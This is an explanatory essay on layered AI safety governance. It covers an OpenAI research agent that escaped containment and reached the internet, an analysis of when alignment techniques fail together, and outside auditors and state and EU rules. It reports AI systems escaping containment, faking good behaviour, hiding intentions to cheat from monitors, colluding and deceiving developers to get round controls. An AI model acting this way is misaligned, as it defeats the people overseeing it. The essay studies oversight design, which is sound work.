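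This incident supports the case for layered protection. Containment failed, but monitoring worked and evidently did not share the weakness that let the agent out. OpenAI learned of the escape within minutes, whereas in July it had started to respond only after a service broke. The slow part was the response. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It does not rely on each researcher to build in an off switch, and if the control itself breaks down, the models' output stops too. This shortens the delay after somebody gives the order, but not the time taken to decide to give it. Rehearsals might speed up that decision, although in 2025 OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continual attempts to break its defences.

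The governance changes came from the whole run of incidents, and OpenAI traces many of them to July rather than to the September pause. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a leading model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the rules.

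A safety case could help expose common causes of failure, because its author has to state what each safeguard is supposed to do and what evidence supports it. Reviewers can then ask whether two safeguards depend on the same service or the same test. Whether they do depends on who they are, and the people at the top have stayed much the same. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

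The advisory group has taken on many jobs. Under the 2025 framework it approves the harm scenarios that the tests are based on, judges the results, assesses the safeguards and advises on changes to the framework. According to 日本時事新聞, it now decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree, though any employee can put one forward. Having a few well-informed people do all this avoids the confusion over responsibility that hurt Commonwealth Bank. But a danger the group fails to imagine will be missing from the scenarios, and therefore from the tests, the safeguards and probably the discussion afterwards.

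### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Committees and monitors are partly a precaution in case training does not make a model behave well. Developers have several techniques for making models behave well, and they talk of stacking these too. In 2025, Dung and Mai, whose calculation with ten independent layers appeared earlier, examined whether such techniques would fail in the same circumstances. They used published research and their own reasoning to assess each of seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them.

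Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods. In the first, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly. In the second, another AI model rates the answers using written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will behave better than the supervisor could demonstrate.

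Two others cost more or have an uncertain price. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them. The table shows which of these five techniques each condition threatens, by Dung and Mai's assessment:

| Condition | Cheap techniques at risk | Debate at risk? | Representation engineering at risk? |
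|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the extra cost of safety | None | Unclear | No |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | All three | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | All three | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Two of three | Yes | No |
| Narrow training on bad examples spreads to wider bad behaviour | All three | Yes | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | All three | Yes | No |
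| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All three | Yes | Yes |

The three techniques that need few resources can all fail under the same five conditions, and two of them can also fail under a sixth, collusion between AI systems. Human raters avoid the sixth only because no second AI system takes part. A company that used all three techniques would therefore gain little extra protection against most of these dangers. Debate and representation engineering share only one of these weaknesses, so they would complement each other much better. Nobody had yet shown, though, that debate works in a highly capable general model or that the two can be combined.

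The remaining two techniques avoid many of the shared conditions but would be expensive. One is an AI system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In the other, a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker systems and trains those systems on the combined result. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for either, because they would fall behind their competitors. Commercial pressure would then be a common cause of failure on the technical side too, since it steers every company towards the techniques that fail together.

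Dung and Mai emphasise that these results are tentative. They ran no experiments. They describe their selection of techniques and conditions as incomplete and expect later evidence to change the assessments. Some entries are already debatable. For example, they mark the method of breaking up tasks as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A condition counts if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques may share a condition that would usually defeat the first but only rarely the second. The number of shared conditions therefore does not show how often techniques fail together.

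Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and tests of dangerous abilities, which they consider promising because these work very differently from the techniques they analysed. OpenAI relies most on this kind of protection while a model is in training. Dung and Mai's analysis gives reason to doubt that several cheap training techniques amount to several separate layers of protection, but it does not count against combining training with containment and monitoring.

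### Why companies want layers, and safety staff close by

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among its principles and explains: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind appealed to the same idea in 2025 when it described how it would prevent misuse. The companies have good reason to use layers, because no known technique is reliable enough to use alone. OpenAI now openly says this is true of training models to behave well, so it relies on containment and monitoring during research, when it knows least about a new model. After public release, containment is no longer possible, and OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests and on investigations afterwards.

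Changing the mix in this way makes sense because the layers have different weaknesses at each stage, but they can still be linked. OpenAI finds it easier to monitor a model that writes out its reasoning, including any intention to cheat. If training taught a model to hide such intentions, its behaviour would look better in tests and monitoring would reveal less. The two layers would then weaken together, which is presumably one reason OpenAI checks how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

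The argument for keeping safety staff close to research is mostly about knowledge and speed. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that protecting stronger models would take "a new level of planning and coordination across the company", because it has to build many safeguards into a model and the systems around it. Somebody who first sees the model a week before release can do little except approve or object. The GPT-4o case also supports this argument, because the only people who sensed a problem before the release were experienced model designers who had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how even the outsiders recently invited to assess the company work on its premises.

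Those testers knew a lot but had little power, and moving them further from the researchers would not have given them more. A company can keep its safety staff near the work and still protect their judgement. For instance, it could ask hands-on testers to write down their verdict before they see the user trial results, and let them delay a release for a few days while someone investigates a doubt. The board, rather than the chief executive, could appoint some members of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports the group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasons. The company could use those records to count how often the group caught something the testers had missed, and how often the chief executive overruled the group.

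## Outside auditors and regulators as further layers for AI companies

If OpenAI counted how often its chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group, people outside the company would have to take its word for the figure. An outside auditor or regulator could check the records. They would not depend on the chief executive for a job, probably would not own OpenAI shares, and would not have spent years absorbing the assumptions of the company's researchers. But if they read only the company's test reports, they would miss any problems the tests had missed.

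Arndorfer and Minto wanted banks to treat external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. AI companies are now getting several outside layers at once, but some of these depend heavily on the companies they check, so being outside a company does not make them separate from it.

### The auditors promised for 31 December

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on the most capable models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

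- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else.

This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. The accord had no dates until the companies agreed some with the White House in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also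 aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. An auditor who starts early could point out gaps in the draft standards, but would then be reviewing rules they had helped write.

Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended". In 2013 the IIA also wanted the second line to check that controls were properly designed. The tests that OpenAI ran on the flattering version of GPT-4o seem to have worked as intended but did not cover flattery, so an auditor who kept to the accord's wording could have approved them.

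Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord's passage on auditors leaves open who pays them, what they may see and whether they can sell the company other services. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but finds questions unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but her question is fair.

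### Illinois from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the terms in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

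The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules remove any shared interest in the company's share price, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. In Gujarat, the hope of repeat business was enough to make auditors underreport factory pollution.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents that the company publishes with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but could make it hard to compare one year's records with the last.

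Under the Act, the auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. Much of the law requires the company to write its own safety framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without noticing that the framework left out a danger. The Act does not appear to require auditors to repeat any of the company's tests, so they will mostly review evidence that the company produced.

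An annual audit would also have come too late to stop most of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o. It is better suited to finding latent conditions, such as a safety team that never has enough time.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company decides what to redact, within limits set by the Act. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue.

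### Reporting duties and the EU code

Neither California's law, in force since January 2026, nor New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins note that this does not oblige them to use any. A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would add third-party verification, according to the bill-tracking page *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026).

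The two states also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will use the 72-hour limit too. These reports tell officials about incidents that managers might prefer to keep inside the company, but a company can report only what it has noticed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 72 hours in Illinois start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The period would therefore have started late for the break-ins of July 2026, which OpenAI was slow to recognise as a security incident.

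Some warnings would also fall outside the definition of a critical incident. In Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent that reached the internet from OpenAI's systems on 20 September injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Illinois partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send its emergency agency a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

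The European Union comes closest to writing the three lines into its rules for AI companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four responsibilities: owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, overseeing the whole process, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Internal auditors and, where appropriate, outsiders can give this assurance to the board or a similar independent body.

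This would help with the confusion at Commonwealth Bank over who owned which risks. It would do less about correlated failure, since a company can assign all four responsibilities to people who rely on the same test results. Another part of the code deals with that problem. Under it, companies should have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

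### Outsiders who run their own tests

The US government also tests models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with companies that let it evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies do not appoint CAISI's staff, and CAISI does not have to rely on their results. If it writes its own tests, it can find a dangerous ability that is missing from a company's report.

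CAISI still needs the companies' cooperation to get access, and outsiders can see little of how the government's reviews work. In August 2026 the White House met AI companies to discuss a framework for reviewing models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan yet to publish the details. Secrecy makes sense for a test about building weapons, since the questions could be dangerous, but less sense for the rules on who must respond when a model fails.

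The table compares the outside layers:

| Layer | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it sees | Who gets its findings | Whose evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Left open | Left open | A board committee | Left open |
| Illinois auditor | The company | The company | Whatever is reasonably necessary, with security limits | The company; the state and public get redacted copies | Mostly the company's |
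| State officials who receive reports | The state | The state; Illinois charges developers fees | What companies report | The state | The company's |
| CAISI | The US government | The US government | Models, by agreement | The US government | Its own |
| Outside assurance under the EU code | The company | Usually the company | Depends on the contract | The board or a similar body | Either |

### Separate sources of information

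Giving these layers their own information is probably the most important way to make them fail together less often, because everyone who relies on a faulty report inherits its errors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, set out what this would take in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as senior staff who do similar assessments. These evaluators would also be able to talk to employees one to one and go directly to the board without managers filtering what they say.

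The failures at Société Générale and Commonwealth Bank support this, but the Credit Suisse failure is a reason not to expect too much, because staff there already had the information they needed.

The main drawback is the security risk, because every outsider with access to an unreleased model could leak it or have their account stolen. The forum accepts exceptions for customers' data and a time-limited process for blacking out sensitive findings before publication. Illinois lets companies keep documents on their own premises.

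These are good reasons to keep some findings from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from the state. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois law as exempting certain information from the state's freedom of information rules, so lawmakers had already thought about how officials could keep information confidential. If a second copy of the audit report is too risky, state officials could read it at the company, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

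The Illinois law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone mainly for research or evaluation. A company can therefore let outsiders test a model early without first publishing the report that the law requires before deployment.

### Appointment and pay

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, although it tested several changes together. Illinois could copy part of it fairly easily, because the Act already lets the state's emergency agency divide its administrative costs among large developers. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. A smaller step would be for the independent board committee to hire the auditor, as a governing body hires a head of internal audit.

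A state that assigned auditors would need enough good ones to choose from. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety specialists may lack audit experience or independence. State officials might also choose badly or give in to political pressure. SB 813, a proposal described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have a state commission set standards for AI auditors and procedures for suspending their registration. A dishonest auditor would then risk suspension as well as the loss of its next contract, but a similar threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

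An evaluator with secure funding can still depend on the company it evaluates. The forum wants funding that continues when findings are unflattering, and its standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes rules on conflicts of interest. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard leaves large gaps. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who wants to test the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, whoever pays. A legal right of access would remove that reason, but it would force companies to admit people they may not trust.

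### Several evaluators and different methods

The forum also wants each company to use several evaluation organisations and to let them publish their disagreements. This could reduce shared failure, but only if the organisations are meaningfully different. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, found that the forum's members had some of the same people on their boards, staff who had come from AI companies, and funding from the same network of donors. Many of these members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

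Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", but these ties are not enough to prove that. People who share donors can still disagree, and donors who fear AI disasters may push evaluators to be too harsh rather than too lenient. Correlated failure is a more modest worry and harder to dismiss. Evaluators who learned the same methods from one another and fear the same dangers may all overlook a danger that somebody from another field would notice.

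A company would struggle to avoid this overlap by hiring only people with no connection to the industry, since most of those who know how to test leading models have worked for or with AI companies. It could instead choose evaluators who use different methods. One could question the model, another could train a copy of it to bring out hidden abilities, and a third could interview the staff who ran the company's own tests. The experiments with panels of language models suggest that variety helps less than people hope. A mixture of methods still seems more promising than several teams running similar question sets, though nobody appears to have measured how much it helps. It also costs more, and the results are harder to compare.

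A shortage of auditors could create a common cause of failure across the industry. Six companies want an auditor by the same date, and if most of them hire the same one or two firms, a mistake in one firm's method could leave several companies exposed. The industry would then have gained only one or two independent layers, even though each company had added one.

### Staff who can go round their managers

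Employees can tell a regulator things that managers have left out of a report, so protecting them gives the regulator information that does not pass through the chief executive. In Illinois, developers may not punish staff responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents for telling the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting system and give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation. Such a rule could have helped at Commonwealth Bank, where warnings went unresolved for years.

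The protection against punishment for reporting a danger may not cover everyone who notices one. An engineer who sees something odd in a training run but has no responsibility for incidents might not qualify. LegiScan's summary mentions that the state's general whistleblower law has a wider protection for people who report violations in good faith, but a danger may not be a violation.

The evidence on protected reporting is encouraging but indirect, because the British Airways pilots who came forward were reporting to their own airline about their own flights. An AI researcher who goes to the state may damage colleagues' careers and the value of their shares, and the law cannot prevent those colleagues from resenting it. Regulators will also receive some mistaken reports and need technical staff to sort them. Above all, staff can report only what worries them, so an anonymous reporting line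 will receive no reports about a model that everyone at the company believes is harmless.

### Planted faults and records of misses

Planting faults would test the reviewers. A company could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability, give it to the evaluators among ordinary models, and see whether they found the ability. To test an auditor who reads documents, someone could remove a failed test from the records and see whether the auditor noticed the gap. The person planting the faults would have to work separately from the usual testers, who might otherwise give the answer away.

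Planted faults would extend the idea behind Gujarat's back-checks to cases where nobody knows the right answer. They would also show whether two reviewers tend to miss the same things. But a deliberately dangerous model needs careful containment, reviewers' time is scarce, and a reviewer who is good at finding artificial faults may be worse at finding natural ones. Auditors also need to know in advance that such tests may happen, or they will reasonably feel that the company has deceived them.

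Keeping records of real misses takes fewer resources. After each incident, a company could record which layers had a chance to catch the problem, which caught it, and what the layers that missed it had relied on. One company may have too few incidents to reveal a pattern, but a state agency that received these records from every large developer could combine them. The Illinois agency already has to prepare annual reports.

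Lawyers may well advise against keeping these records, because an attorney general could use a frank list of missed warnings as evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator could promise not to use the records to impose penalties unless a company had acted deliberately, much as British Airways promised its pilots. The drawback is that some careless companies would escape a fine.

### Another reviewer or another tester

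If a company can afford only one more outside layer, the best choice depends on why problems get past its existing layers. Suppose ten dangerous abilities would get through, eight because the company's tests never looked for them and two because everybody overlooked them in its reports. An auditor who reviews the reports and catches 90% of what people overlooked would still let 8.2 through on average, because the reports don't include the eight that the tests missed. An evaluator who runs separate tests and finds only 40% of abilities of either kind would reduce the average to six.

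If the tests missed only two of the ten and people overlooked eight, the auditor would leave 2.8 and the evaluator would still leave six.

| Why the ten abilities got through | Left after adding the auditor | Left after adding the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Eight untested, two overlooked | 8.2 | 6 |
| Two untested, eight overlooked | 2.8 | 6 |

The evaluator's advantage in the first case also depends on using different tests from the company's. If the evaluator reused most of the company's questions, and so found fewer than one in eight of the abilities the company had not tested for, the auditor would be the better choice.

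These figures are invented, but they show why records of past misses are worth having before a company buys another layer. A company could pay for that layer by merging two committees that read the same report and ask similar questions, then spending the saving on separate tests. It would lose some chances to notice what one committee had overlooked, so the merger would be a mistake for a company whose main problem was ignored warnings. A fourth layer much like the others can still catch something, as the bank calculation showed, so merging layers makes sense only if the money goes to a check that is more independent of the existing ones.

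Illinois can let a developer meet its requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state considers substantially equivalent. This would spare companies duplicate work and let scarce specialists concentrate on one thorough review. But if other states did the same, every company would depend on one set of federal standards, and a danger missing from those standards could be overlooked everywhere. Separate state reviews would protect against this only if the states asked different questions. Their current laws are so similar that the reviews would probably share many gaps.

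### Who has to act

More checkers also leave more room for shirking. A new model might soon pass an internal safety team, an outside auditor, a board committee and CAISI, and each could assume that another had closely examined the test for biological weapons. Individual feedback helped in the simulated control room, and Illinois moves partway toward this by requiring the lead auditor to sign the report and list everyone who worked on it. The auditor must also assess whether the company has named senior staff to carry out its safety duties and given them enough power to do so.

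However, the auditor signs off on compliance with the law, not on the decision to release a model, which stays with the company under both the accord and the Illinois law. This is sensible in one way, because an auditor who could approve releases would share responsibility for them and might be reluctant to criticise them later. But it also means that a company can fail to act adequately on an auditor's warning, as Commonwealth Bank did with its three Red reports.

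The accord calls for the board committee to make sure that the company deals with any issues, but its published timetable sets no deadline for this. The committee could assign each warning to one director, who would have to answer it in writing by a fixed date and send a copy to the auditor. This would add no new layer and cost very little, and it would be clear which director to question if the company still did nothing.
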